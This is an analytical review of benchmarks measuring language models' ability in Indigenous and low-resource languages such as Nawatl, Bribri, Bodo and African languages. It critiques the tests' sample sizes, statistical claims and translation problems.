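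The models may have relied partly on Spanish words. Many Indigenous languages borrow from Spanish, and a model can recognize these loanwords without knowing the surrounding grammar. In *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues (2025) found that 8% of the words in one Quechua prompt were Spanish. They also cite mixed forms such as *inversionistakunapaq*, "for investors", in which the Spanish *inversionista* is still easy to see. If the missing word appears in the Indigenous sentence as a loanword, the model only has to copy it. Removing such items would show how much of the gain depends on knowledge of the Indigenous language itself.

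The gains of 6 to 8 points are the least certain, because the table contains 39 comparisons and about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no model could use any of the sentences. A real gain could also go undetected where there were few items. Chatino had only 165, too few to establish that GPT-4.1's gain of 8 points was real. Rarámuri had 444 items and no model gained more than 3 points, which is better evidence that the models got next to nothing from the sentences.

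Naming a language correctly was a poor predictor of understanding it. GPT-4.1 named Wayuunaiki correctly 92% of the time, but seeing Wayuunaiki sentences did not improve its gap-filling score. Awajún sentences raised its score by 10 points, even though it never named Awajún. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that a model may need to identify a language before it can understand it. The Awajún result counts against this if identifying a language means producing its name, though the gap-filling prompt did tell the model which language it was reading.

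### Asking about grammar

The third task covered only Nawatl and Bribri. A model read a sentence and chose, for example, its verb's tense or person from a list. On the 1,949 Nawatl questions, Gemini scored 66%, DeepSeek 60% and GPT-4.1 55%, while random guessing would score 27%. The smaller models scored between 25% and 31%. On the 1,111 Bribri questions, every model scored between 19% and 29%, while random guessing would score 22%.

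These figures measure different knowledge in the two languages. Almost half the Nawatl questions were about person, which Nawatl usually marks with a prefix on the verb. Another 11% were about whether the sentence was negative, and a model can answer most of those by recognizing the word *amo*, "not". About two-thirds of the Bribri questions were about tense or aspect, with options as specific as "continuous imperfect" and "potential future". Random guessing is also a lenient standard, because a model might beat it without reading the sentence by always choosing the most common value of each feature.

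A question about grammar also tests whether the model can describe grammar. Many Nawatl speakers could not name the aspect of a verb they use correctly every day. Chen and Jumelet (2026) show how much this can matter in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, using MultiBLiMP, a benchmark of 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair is correct, and the other has a single agreement error, as in "many details remains to be worked out". The model doesn't have to answer a question. It gets a point if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

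They then asked the models which sentence in each of the same pairs was grammatical. The chat version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 79% by probability and 57% when asked. Averaged over the largest chat model from each of six families, the scores were 78% and 70%. Testing models with questions can therefore considerably underestimate their grammatical ability. This happened mostly in languages with plenty of text. In languages with very little, even the scores by probability were often close to chance, so there was little ability to underestimate. MultiBLiMP doesn't include Bribri, so the poor result on the Bribri grammar questions can't be checked this way.

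### What post-training changes

To build a chat model, a company first trains a base model to predict text, as in the training experiments, and then trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This second stage, post-training, mostly uses languages with a lot of text. If post-training made a model worse at other languages, it would account for part of the capability gap, and companies could fix that part without collecting more text.

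Chen and Jumelet compared base and post-trained versions of the same models. The table gives the average scores by probability for the largest model in each of the six families. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the drop from base to post-trained as a share of the base model's lead over chance.

| Tokens of web text in the language | Base model | Post-trained model | Drop in points | Share of lead over chance lost |
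|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

They conclude that low-resource languages lose the most from post-training. The lowest-resource group had the smallest drop in points, but the models had much less to lose there and lost a larger share of it. Individual sentence pairs also support this conclusion. When the base model had preferred the correct sentence by the same margin, the odds that post-training reversed this preference were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest-resource group as in the highest. Some of the drop may be due to how the models were tested, because the base models saw plain sentences and the post-trained models saw them inside a chat format.

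Measured in points, the gap between the top and bottom rows is 32.5 before post-training and 32.0 after. Nearly all of the gap on this test was already there in the base models, which fits the evidence that scarce training text is a main cause.

MultiBLiMP includes two Nawatl varieties from the state of Puebla, but its results for them are hard to interpret. On 207 pairs in Highland Puebla Nawatl, post-training lowered the largest Gemma 4 model's score from 71% to 62% but raised the largest Qwen 3.5 model's from 71% to 73%. Size made almost no difference. A Qwen 3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 70%, about the same as the Gemma 4 base model with 31 billion. If the test measured knowledge of Nawatl, the larger model should have done better. A preference for shorter or more common word forms might produce a score of about 70% without any such knowledge.

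All 23 base models scored 22% or less on the nine pairs in Tupinambá, an Indigenous language of Brazil. Guessing would score about 50%, so something about the incorrect forms led the models to favor them. Most models scored close to 50% on the second Nawatl variety, which has only 38 pairs.

Chen and Jumelet also found that prompts affected scores. Putting a short statement before each sentence, such as "The following is a sentence in German", raised the average score of the post-trained models by about two points, whether the statement was in English or in the language itself. Statements in the language itself helped low-resource languages most. Scores from bare sentences thus understate what the models can do in these languages, just as prompts without examples did for Bribri. Language models also wrote and checked the statements, so some may contain mistakes that a speaker would have caught.

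### Wikipedia and the amount of text

In Vasselli and colleagues' first task, models most reliably named Quechua, Guarani, Aymara, Nawatl and Wayuunaiki, the only five of the 13 Indigenous languages with their own Wikipedia. Wikipedia may help models learn a language's name because its web addresses and page data attach the name to a large amount of text in that language. The team adds that having a Wikipedia may simply be a sign that a language has more text on the web in general.

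The gap-filling results suggest that Wikipedia itself plays a limited role. Two of the three models gained nothing from sentences in Wayuunaiki, whose Wikipedia has only 695 articles, while all three gained from sentences in Awajún and Shipibo-Konibo, which have no Wikipedia. A model may learn a language's name from a small Wikipedia without learning much of the language.

The five languages with a Wikipedia are also the five with the most speakers, so the number of speakers is another possible explanation. The Inter-American Development Bank's assessment helps separate the effect of speaker numbers from that of online text, since it includes Basque, which has fewer speakers than Nawatl but far more text online.

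Lucas and colleagues tested seven Indigenous languages alongside Basque, Catalan and Spanish. They used five models that were current in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3. Each model wrote an article, wrote an email and summarised a document, first from a brief request and then from a detailed one, for a total of 30 replies per language. The team rated replies from 0 to 10 for expression, understanding of the task and cultural fit. Microsoft sponsored the work, and LLYC, a communications consultancy, carried it out. The table shows each language's average ratings and the size of its Wikipedia.

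| Language | Average rating | Wikipedia entries |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (fixed) | 1,992,728 |
| Catalan | 8.58 | 764,108 |
| Basque | 6.92 | 448,156 |
| Quechua | 3.72 | 24,073 |
| Nawatl | 3.42 | 4,312 |
| Guarani | 2.77 | 5,828 |
| Aymara | 2.53 | 5,186 |
| K'iche' | 1.25 | 0 |

By the team's figures, Basque has about 750,000 speakers and Nawatl about 1.8 million, yet Basque was rated twice as high, so the number of speakers is clearly not what matters most. The team reports a correlation of 0.91 between the ratings and the number of Wikipedia entries, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between the three European languages and the rest. For the five Indigenous languages alone, the team's figures give a correlation of about 0.72, which is weak evidence with only five points. Nawatl was rated above Guarani and Aymara despite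 having fewer entries than either.

The assessment also states that the amount of training data determines 84% of performance, but this misreads a correlation of 0.84. That correlation means the amount of data statistically accounts for about 71% of the variance in the ratings (0.84 squared), and it doesn't show that one causes the other.

Another reason for caution is that Lucas and colleagues machine-translated the prompts. For languages without a good automatic translator, they used whichever language model gave the best result, judged partly by the replies its translations produced. K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, had no automatic translator. A model may therefore have received a garbled request in K'iche' and a fluent one in Basque, and would then have been rated lower in K'iche' because of the translation.

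Some of the reported errors fit this suspicion. Throughout the experiments, the models confused "I" and "you" in the instructions, a mistake that a translator could easily have introduced beforehand. For a longer questionnaire in Quechua and Guarani, the team machine-translated the replies back into Spanish and scored the translations. This adds a second possible source of error, and it can also turn clumsy Quechua into good Spanish.

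Other findings hardly depend on translation quality. A fifth of the replies to Nawatl prompts were in Spanish and another fifth in English. Anyone can count these replies without knowing Nawatl, and they are useless to someone who reads only Nawatl. Commercial models did much better than open ones in Nawatl, with average ratings of 4.89 and 1.22. Adding detail to the request corrected 38% of the wrong answers in Nawatl, though by the design of the test this is only about three answers out of eight.

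### Exam questions and a reading test

Two further tests avoid machine translation. *INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,207 multiple-choice questions from official examinations for university teachers and PhD applicants in India. The questions are in 11 languages, including Santali and Bodo, which Indigenous peoples of India speak. FineWeb2, a large cleaned collection of web text, has only about 0.8 million words in each of these two languages, an eighth of the size of π-YALLI, the Nawatl corpus.

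GPT-5 averaged 45% over the languages with the least text, the highest of 19 models. It scored 40% in Santali and 32% in Bodo, against a chance level of 25%. The two languages have the same amount of web text, so that doesn't explain the gap. Differences in the questions may partly explain it, because each language has its own examination. Only 37% of the Bodo questions are ordinary multiple-choice, compared with 73% overall, and the rest involve tasks such as matching lists or putting events in order. Format can't be the whole reason, since Dogri has even fewer ordinary questions and GPT-5 scored 46% in it. Dogri is closely related to Hindi and Punjabi, so a model can draw on text in those languages, while Bodo has no such relative.

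Most of the questions test factual knowledge. Only 11% of the Santali questions are about language, and the authors label none of the Bodo questions this way. A model that fails a question on Bodo literature may understand the question but not know the answer. Asking the same question in English would show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has trouble reading Bodo. Without that comparison, the scores show that GPT-5 would be a poor source of information for a Bodo student, but they are weak evidence of how well it reads Bodo.

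Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, removed the need for outside knowledge. A typical item states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, and then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted 40 such items from English into 11 other languages, each working in their native language. Forty native speakers per language answered them, as did three models. None of the languages is an Indigenous language of the Americas. These are five of the twelve, with the estimated share of correct answers:

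| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

The amount of text in a language does not fully explain these results. English has the most text, but no model did best in it, and GPT-4o did clearly better in Catalan, which has a small fraction of the text. The Catalan result varies by model, since Grok-3 did worse in Catalan than in English and DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well in both. Japanese is stronger evidence, because it has far more text online than Catalan and its speakers found the items easy, yet all three models did little better than a coin toss.

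Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may suit some languages better than others, and they also found that languages close to Spanish did better. Models can draw on the huge amount of Spanish text when they process Catalan, so Catalan's good result fits with the amount of text being important, as long as text in related languages counts too. This is discouraging for Nawatl, which has no close relative with a large presence online. The test items all follow one narrow sentence pattern, and other kinds of sentence might produce a different ranking.

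### Newer generations of models

Every commercial model in these tests has a successor, so the scores are out of date. The MultiBLiMP results give some idea of what a new generation changes, because they include older and newer versions of two model families. On the languages with the least text, the largest Gemma 3 base model scored 66.7% by probability, and the largest Gemma 4 base model scored 68.6%. Scores rose from 63.3% to 66.3% between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5.

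The chat versions improved much more when Chen and Jumelet asked them which sentence was grammatical. Over all 101 languages, accuracy rose from 74% to 82% in Gemma and from 69% to 80% in Qwen. A current model would therefore probably beat the 66% Gemini 2.0 Flash scored on the Nawatl grammar questions, but some of the improvement could come from being better at answering questions in general. The gap-filling task would be better to repeat, because that general skill raises scores both with and without the Nawatl sentence.

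## Small hand-built tests, with Central Nawatl as the worked case

A hand-built test consists of items that people wrote or ranked for a particular language. It avoids some of the doubts about the prompted tests, in which language models wrote the wrong options and translation programs wrote some of the instructions. But writing and ranking items takes speakers' time, so these tests are usually short and therefore measure ability imprecisely. The sentence-ranking test for Central Nawatl has 30 lists of five sentences. Researchers have used it to compare chatbots with much smaller Nawatl models and to decide whether a new kind of training text is worth adding.

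### Making the Nawatl test

In a December 2025 paper, Guzmán-Landa and colleagues describe how they built a Central Nawatl test. One annotator wrote 30 reference sentences in Spanish. The team split these into six blocks of five and gave each block to an annotator, who wrote five candidate sentences per reference, some closer to it in meaning than others. A bilingual speaker then translated all 180 sentences into Central Nawatl. The ranking treated as correct is the consensus of five annotators. The whole test contains 1,272 words.

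People wrote every sentence, but in Spanish first. The Nawatl vocabulary and spelling are one translator's, and any translation error affects the results of every model tested.

One reference sentence is about an oppressed people rising up against the tyranny of its rulers. The annotators ranked its candidates like this:

| Rank | Candidate, in English | Nawatl words or roots it shares with the reference |
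|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dictator always causes a popular revolution | *altepe-* (people), *tekiwah* (ruler) |
| 2 | An oppressed people seeks to rebel | *kitlalpachowa* (oppress), *moketsa* (rise up) |
| 3 | The rebellion of the people worries their rulers | *moketsa*, *tekiwah* |
| 4 | People get the governments they deserve | *tekiwahkayotl* (government) |
| 5 | A republic is a system of government | *tekiwahkayotl* |

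Many readers would rank the second candidate first because it repeats most of the reference. A model that did so and otherwise followed the annotators would score 0.8 on this list instead of 1. Some words also help a model that is strong in Spanish. *Alteperebolosion*, in the first candidate, ends in a respelled *revolución*, and *repoblikah*, in the last, is *república*.

### The ranking of June 2025

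The team gave the test to eight chatbots on 9 and 10 June 2025, with instructions in French and sentences in Nawatl. The team also tested FastText, which represents each word as a list of numbers. To compare sentences with such a method, researchers usually average the lists for all the words in each sentence, ignoring word order, and check how similar the averages are.

The table combines scores from the December paper and Guzmán-Landa and colleagues' earlier paper from October 2025. The last column converts τ into the number of pairs, out of the test's 300, that a model ordered the same way as the annotators.

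| Model | τ | Pairs in the annotators' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.693 | 254 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.607 | 241 |
| FastText, real text plus second grammar | 0.540 | 231 |
| FastText, real text plus first grammar | 0.527 | 229 |
| FastText, real text only (October paper) | 0.513 | 227 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.513 | 227 |
| FastText, real text only (December paper) | 0.493 | 224 |
| Grok 3 | 0.487 | 223 |
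| Copilot | 0.473 | 221 |
| Mistral Large | 0.387 | 208 |
| ChatGPT-4 mini | 0.367 | 205 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.233 | 185 |
| Random order | 0 | 150 |

FastText, trained on real Nawatl and on sentences that a program generated from a grammar, came third, behind Gemini and Claude and ahead of the other six chatbots. That is striking for a 2017 method that anyone can train on an ordinary computer. The conference version, *Nawatl Context-Free Grammars for Natural Language Processing* (Guzman Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues, 2026), still concludes that such inexpensive methods often beat some large models. The chatbots' developers have since released stronger ones, so the table only shows how chatbots performed in mid-2025.

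### Sentences from a grammar

The generated text comes from a context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace a symbol with other symbols or with words, whatever stands around it. The main pattern in the second grammar, slightly simplified, is:

- sentence → verb phrase, subject, object
- verb phrase → (negation) (time word) (intensity word) *ki-* + verb
- subject → (quantity word) (adjective) (possessive) noun
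- object → (adjective) (possessive) noun (place word)

The prefix *ki-* marks a third-person object, and the parts in brackets are optional. Leaving them all out gives sentences such as *kitta tlakatl kalli*, "a man sees a house". The first grammar followed the European pattern of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The second puts the verb first, which is the usual order in Nawatl, but it covers only the present tense and third-person singular subjects.

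The grammar can build about 1.18 trillion sentences from a few dozen words. It has 11 choices for negation, 11 for time, 4 for intensity and 27 verbs, which combine into 13,068 verb phrases. These combine in turn with 6,720 subjects and 13,440 objects, built the same way. Most of the sentences would be nearly identical, so the team generated sentences with empty slots for the optional words and filled the slots at random, following the frequencies in real Nawatl text. This produced about 1.96 million sentences, or 6 million words, which nearly doubled the 6.6 million words of real text in π-YALLI.

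Grammatical sentences can still be absurd. For the first grammar, a filter removed sentences that paired a verb for living things with a lifeless noun. In a sample from the second, consecutive sentences have "your grandfather" burying my flower, my wife, my father, my mother, my bird and my coyote. FastText gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar surroundings, so it could learn from such text which words are nouns and how they change after "my". The text could also make a flower and a coyote look more alike than they are. The test has to show whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

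### A gain of seven pairs

In the December paper, adding the second grammar's text raised FastText's score from 0.493 to 0.540, which the team reports as a 9% increase. On a test with 300 pairs, FastText put seven more pairs in the same order as the annotators, and all seven could come from one list.

The uncertainty of a score on 30 lists is much larger than this. For a random order of *n* candidates, the variance of τ is

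2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)),

which is 1/6 when *n* is 5. The standard deviation for one list is the square root of this, about 0.41. Dividing by the square root of 30 gives a standard error of about 0.075 for the average over the test. Strictly, this holds for a model whose rankings have nothing to do with the annotators', but it is a fair guide to the size of the uncertainty for better models too. The gain of 0.047 is smaller than one standard error.

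A comparison of two models on the same lists can be more precise than this suggests. If some lists are hard for both models, that difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of *r* between the two models' scores on individual lists, the standard error of the difference is

0.075 × √(2(1 − r)).

For unrelated scores (r = 0) this is about 0.106. At r = 0.8 it is 0.047, the same size as the gain. The gain would pass the usual 5% threshold only if the correlation were about 0.95 or higher. Scores from two FastText models that share at least half their training text could be that highly correlated, but the correlation can't be worked out from the averages.

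Results for the individual pairs would also help. The net gain of seven could mean that the grammar's text corrected seven pairs and spoiled none, which would be fairly good evidence of an improvement, or that it corrected 27 and spoiled 20, which could easily be chance. The team has put the test and its programs online, so other researchers could make this comparison.

FastText starts from random numbers, so training it twice on the same text gives slightly different scores. The team made five runs for each evaluation and reported the maximum, which is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean of the five. If both sides of a comparison are the best of five, most of this inflation cancels, but the comparison is noisier than one between means, because the best of five varies about one and a half times as much as the mean of five.

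Each score in the table seems to cover all 30 lists in the test, and the maximum was probably taken over repeated runs. The two papers describe the maxima as coming from "leave-one-out" tests, and a caption in the December paper mentions leaving out three, which would normally mean that each score omits some of the lists. But reversing one pair changes the average over 30 lists by exactly 1/150, and all twelve scores are multiples of 1/150, allowing for rounding. Averages over 29 or 27 lists would not fit this pattern.

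The starting score is uncertain too. The October paper reports 0.513 for FastText on the real text alone, while the December paper reports 0.493 for what appears to be the same setup, with the same corpus version, FastText mode and four common words removed. Compared with 0.513, adding the second grammar's text gained only four pairs, and adding the first grammar's gained two. Differences in text preparation may explain the discrepancy, since the October paper counts 417,000 sentences in this version of the corpus and the December paper counts 364,000.

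It would also be wrong to credit the grammar with the twelve-pair difference between the mean of 0.459 in Guzmán-Landa and colleagues' duplication experiment and the maximum of 0.540. This compares a mean with a maximum, and the spelling probably differed too. The team converted different Nawatl spellings into one for the grammar experiments, while the duplication paper leaves such normalisation to future work.

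A better experiment would use the same spelling throughout and compare mean scores from many FastText training runs on each of three corpora: the real text, the real text plus the grammar's sentences, and two copies of the real text. The duplicated text is a necessary control because copying the corpus also raised scores somewhat, so the grammar's sentences may have helped only by giving FastText more to train on. The current evidence is compatible with a modest benefit from the grammar, no benefit, or a slight loss.

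Third place in the ranking is just as uncertain. FastText's best score is four pairs above DeepSeek's, eight above Grok's and ten above Copilot's, and only ten below Claude's. Even Gemini's lead of 23 pairs needs to be confirmed with a paired comparison, because it is only about one and a half standard errors if the two models' scores on the lists are unrelated.

### When speakers disagree

All of this treats the annotators' ranking as correct, but an earlier test shows how much speakers can differ. Torres-Moreno and colleagues gave 27 Nawatl speakers 23 reference words, each with five candidates to rank by closeness in meaning. The participants were academics and master's students who speak and write Nawatl for their work or studies. The words came from several varieties and spellings, though most were Central Nawatl in a modern alphabet.

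The team measured agreement with Kendall's W, which extends the idea behind τ to more than two rankings. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the candidates all end up with the same total. For *m* judges and *n* candidates,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where *S* measures how far apart the totals are. To get it, add up the ranks that each candidate received, subtract the average total from each, square the results and add them. For the three judges who ranked an aeroplane, an eagle and a coyote by closeness to "bird", the totals are 5, 4 and 9. The average is 6, so *S* is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and W is 168/216, or 0.78.

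The mean W over the 23 words was 0.389, ranging from 0.19 for *melawak*, "correct", to 0.60 for *noyollo*, "my heart". With 27 speakers ranking, even 0.19 is more agreement than random rankings would normally produce. But a W of 0.389 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.37 between two speakers' rankings.

Torres-Moreno and colleagues think some of the disagreement arose because participants did not recognise certain words, which were regional, archaic or spelled in an unfamiliar way. Speakers who don't recognise a word have to guess where it belongs, so a low W on such an item reflects unfamiliarity with the word or its spelling and is not evidence that speakers have vague ideas about its meaning.

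Other differences came from how people interpreted "close in meaning". Some matched *tlahtolli*, "word" or "story", with *onikkak*, "I heard it", apparently because the two form a phrase. For *nemi*, which means both "live" and "walk", participants tended to choose *yoli*, "be alive", where the researchers had thought of *chantia*, "reside". The researchers suspect that participants were working from Spanish translations of the words.

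For *noyollo*, the researchers expected speakers to choose "my hand" or "my dear friend", but speakers strongly preferred *yoli*, which shares a root with the word for heart. They agreed more on *noyollo* than on any other word. If the researchers had written the answer key on their own, they would have marked most of the speakers wrong.

To get one ranking per word, the team added up the ranks from all the speakers, which is called a Borda count. They also removed the participants furthest from the consensus, partly to avoid bias and partly to prevent ties by having an odd number of judges. But a Borda count can tie even with an odd number of judges. In one of the paper's own examples, three judges rank three foods and every food gets a total of 6. If the people removed spoke another variety of Nawatl, their answers were correct for that variety, and removing them moved the consensus further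 towards the majority's.

A consensus can't match the ranking of everyone who contributed to it, so a score of 1 is a strange target for a model. The average correlation between one judge's ranks and the group's average ranks is the square root of W, which is about 0.62 for the word test. Kendall's τ is usually lower than this kind of correlation, so a typical speaker would score perhaps 0.5 against the consensus of all 27. A model with that score would be as close to the consensus as a typical speaker is.

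Annotators may agree more on the sentence test than on the word test, since a sentence gives more context than a word and the whole test uses one person's spelling. Neither grammar paper reports how much its five annotators agreed. If they agreed only as much as the speakers in the word test, the average ranks from two separate panels of five would have a correlation of about 0.75, and roughly one pair in five, or about 60 of the 300, would change order between the panels. FastText's scores with and without the grammar differ by seven pairs. With that level of agreement, it would also be unclear whether Gemini's 0.693 is below or above an ordinary speaker's score.

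The test's makers could settle this by publishing each annotator's ranking. Other researchers could then score each annotator against the other four and score the models the same way. They could also drop the pairs on which the annotators split three to two, since neither order is clearly correct.

### A hundred items per language

*Global PIQA* is a much larger hand-built project, but its test in each language is small. Chang and Arnett (2025) organised 335 researchers in 65 countries, who wrote questions about everyday physical knowledge in 116 language varieties. Nearly all wrote directly in the language being tested, and a native speaker checked every item. Each item has two options, so random guessing scores 50% on average. A Yoruba item asks whether to thin palm oil before cooking by heating it or by adding cold water. About 60% of the items refer to local foods, customs or other things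 specific to a culture.

The official version has 100 items per language. If a model scores 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The table shows how the interval narrows with more items.

| Items | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 300 | ±6 points | ±5 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±4 points |
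| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

Some papers that use the benchmark report these margins. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) gives an accuracy of 61% on 100 items with an interval from 51% to 70%, so the second digit means little. Scores in *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) differ by multiples of 3.33 points, which implies only 30 items per language. In that paper, the same Llama model scored 40%, 67% and 37% on the Gulf Arabic items when run in three different ways. It did ten points better in Hungarian than in English, a difference of three questions.

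Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average over all languages, at 91.7%. In eight of the 116 varieties no model reached 80%:

| Language | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | GPT-5 mini | 60% |
| Manipuri, Meitei script | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 63% |
| Urhobo | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 64% |
| Burushaski | Phi-4 | 66% |
| Lingala | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% |
| Idoma | Gemma SEA-LION, 9 billion parameters | 71% |
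| Chakavian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% |
| Isoko | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% |

GPT-5 mini, Phi-4 and the small Gemma models trail well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on average, yet they come first in five of these languages. This is suspicious because luck would produce the same pattern. Chang and Arnett's main results cover 21 models, and they tested others as well. If 21 models guessed independently on 100 two-option items, the best would score about 59% on average, and there would be a 45% chance of at least one reaching 60%. The best result in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, is therefore no evidence that any model has learned the language. The chance of at least one model reaching 64% by guessing would be about 7%, and the chance of one reaching 71% would be close to zero, so at least one model does seem to have learned some Idoma.

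The items differ from language to language, so small gaps between languages are hard to interpret even where the margins of error are narrow. Manipuri appears twice, with a best score of 63% in Meitei script and 88% in Bengali script. The 25-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but the script may not have caused it, because all the items in Meitei script are culturally specific, compared with only 17% of those in Bengali script.

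Global PIQA's first version contains no Indigenous language of the Americas. Its entries from the region are varieties of European languages, such as Mexican and Peruvian Spanish. It does include Hawaiian, an Indigenous language of the Pacific, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95%. That score is an exception to the general pattern, though only 31% of the Hawaiian items are culturally specific, compared with 100% of the Ekpeye items. Chang and Arnett planned to add Indigenous languages of the Americas and a set of translated items common to all the languages, which would make comparisons easier. *Mimir* (2026), a paper on a small reasoning model, cites a 2026 version of the benchmark whose title no longer limits it to physical reasoning.

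Hand-checking missed some errors in the first version. When the organisers machine-translated the items into English to inspect them, they found two sets in which many of the recorded answers were reversed. The contributors corrected those answers. If the errors had stayed, a model with perfect knowledge would have scored lower than one that guessed, and collecting more items from the same contributors would have made that false result look more certain.

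### Whether small samples inflate scores

In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (June 2026), Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues recommend at least 300 items per language. They drew random subsets of 50 to 500 items from a test in 16 African languages. In each item, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so the chance level is 33%. They tested two models of about 0.6 billion parameters, XLM-R and AfroXLM-R, on each subset. Neither model learned from the items, so any change in the scores came from which items were in the subset.

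Scores on small subsets varied more, as expected. But Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that small subsets make models look better than they are, because larger ones include harder items. For example, XLM-R's accuracy in Yoruba fell from 35% on 50 items to 29% on 500.

Random selection can't have this effect on average. Suppose a test has *N* items and the model answers *K* correctly. A random subset of *n* items includes each item with probability *n*/*N*, so the expected number of correct answers is *K* × *n*/*N*. Dividing by *n* gives an expected accuracy of *K*/*N*, the same as on the full test. The expected share of hard items is also the same whatever the size of the subset.

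The drop in scores still needs explaining. XLM-R's average accuracy across the 16 languages fell from 31.3% on 50 items to 30.0% on 500, though it rose in four languages. AfroXLM-R's average fell from 38.0% to 32.9%, with drops in all 16 languages, which looks like strong evidence of a trend.

The high starting scores may be a single coincidence. The printed averages and spreads at 50 items fit three random draws per language. The average of three draws has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so starting 5 points too high is unremarkable. The languages also share the same items in translation. If the program drew the same item numbers for each language, as programs often do, one lucky draw would raise the score in all 16.

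AfroXLM-R's answers make this more likely. The study also reports the F1 score, which here averages a model's performance over the three possible answers. A model that always gave the same answer would be right a third of the time and have an average F1 of about 0.17. On 500 items, AfroXLM-R's F1 was between 0.17 and 0.22 in every language. It seems to have given one answer almost every time, so its accuracy was close to the share of items in the subset for which that answer was right, which would be the same in Zulu as in Swahili.

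XLM-R's results are odd in a different way. Its developer had trained it for this task, yet it scored 33% in Swahili and only 25% in Shona on 500 items. Guessing would very rarely produce a score as low as 25% on that many items. A model can score that far below chance if it recognises something about the sentences but the scoring program mixes up the answer codes. Such a mix-up could explain the poor scores in general, and would be worth ruling out before using them to plan other tests.

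The figure of 300 items comes from the point at which scores became stable. This method also makes the scores look more precise than they are. For a model scoring 33%, separate samples of 500 items would give scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, but the subsets in the study mostly differed by less than 1 point because they were drawn from the same limited set of items, and large subsets shared most of their questions. Subsets that included the whole test would show no variation, but the score would still be an uncertain measure of how the model handles new sentences.

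A test of 300 items has a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a score of 60% from 75% but not from 63%. The choice of 300 is arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues' advice to report the spread of scores as well as the average is sound for a test of any size.

Small tests inflate scores when only the best of several runs, models or training texts is reported. The top result is partly due to luck, and luck matters more when there are fewer items. This applies to the maxima for FastText and to the best model in each language of Global PIQA. The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of items and report its score on another, which is difficult when a language has only 30 lists.

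### What thirty lists can show

Large differences are clear despite these uncertainties. Gemini put 69 more pairs in the annotators' order than Llama did, a gap of more than four standard errors even without a paired comparison. Llama scored about three standard errors above chance, perhaps with help from loanwords and repeated words. FastText trained on π-YALLI beat the versions that other developers had trained on Wikipedia or general web pages by around 40 pairs, so someone choosing between those versions for a Central Nawatl search tool would not need a bigger test.

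Averages over many languages are also more precise. On Global PIQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.6% in Western European languages and 80.2% in Sub-Saharan African languages. The African average is based on 1,600 items, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points, so the regional gap is well established on these items even though the order of individual languages is not.

A small test is also short enough for a speaker to read every answer. If a model makes a certain kind of mistake, such as mixing up who did what to whom, on one item in ten, it has a 96% chance of making that mistake at least once in 30 items. For a mistake on one item in five, the chance is over 99%. A speaker who notices the mistake can write twenty more items that test for it, which takes less work than enlarging the whole test. Not finding a mistake is weaker evidence, because a model that gets through 30 items without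 making it could still make it about once in every ten.

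## Translated benchmarks

A translated benchmark is much cheaper to make than a hand-built test because the questions and answers already exist. The usual source is MMLU, an English test of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 school and professional subjects. Few language communities could write that many questions, but a program can translate them quickly. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) provides the whole test in 42 languages, nearly 590,000 questions in all.

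The items are also parallel, meaning that each question is the same in every language. Unlike Global PIQA's separately written questions, they allow a direct comparison between languages if the translation preserves their meaning and difficulty, which it often doesn't.

### What an error costs

Suppose that a model would get 80% on a four-option test in Nawatl if every question were sound, but translation has reduced 15% of the questions to guesswork. A wrong word may have left no correct option, for example. The model still scores 80% on the sound questions and gets 25%, the chance level, on the others:

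0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 25% = 68% + 3.75% ≈ 72%.

If the model also scores 80% in Spanish, the measured gap is about 8 points even though the model is equally capable in both languages. Weaker models lose less, since one that would score 40% on a sound test drops by only about 2 points and one that guesses throughout loses nothing. Faulty items therefore also make strong and weak models look more alike.

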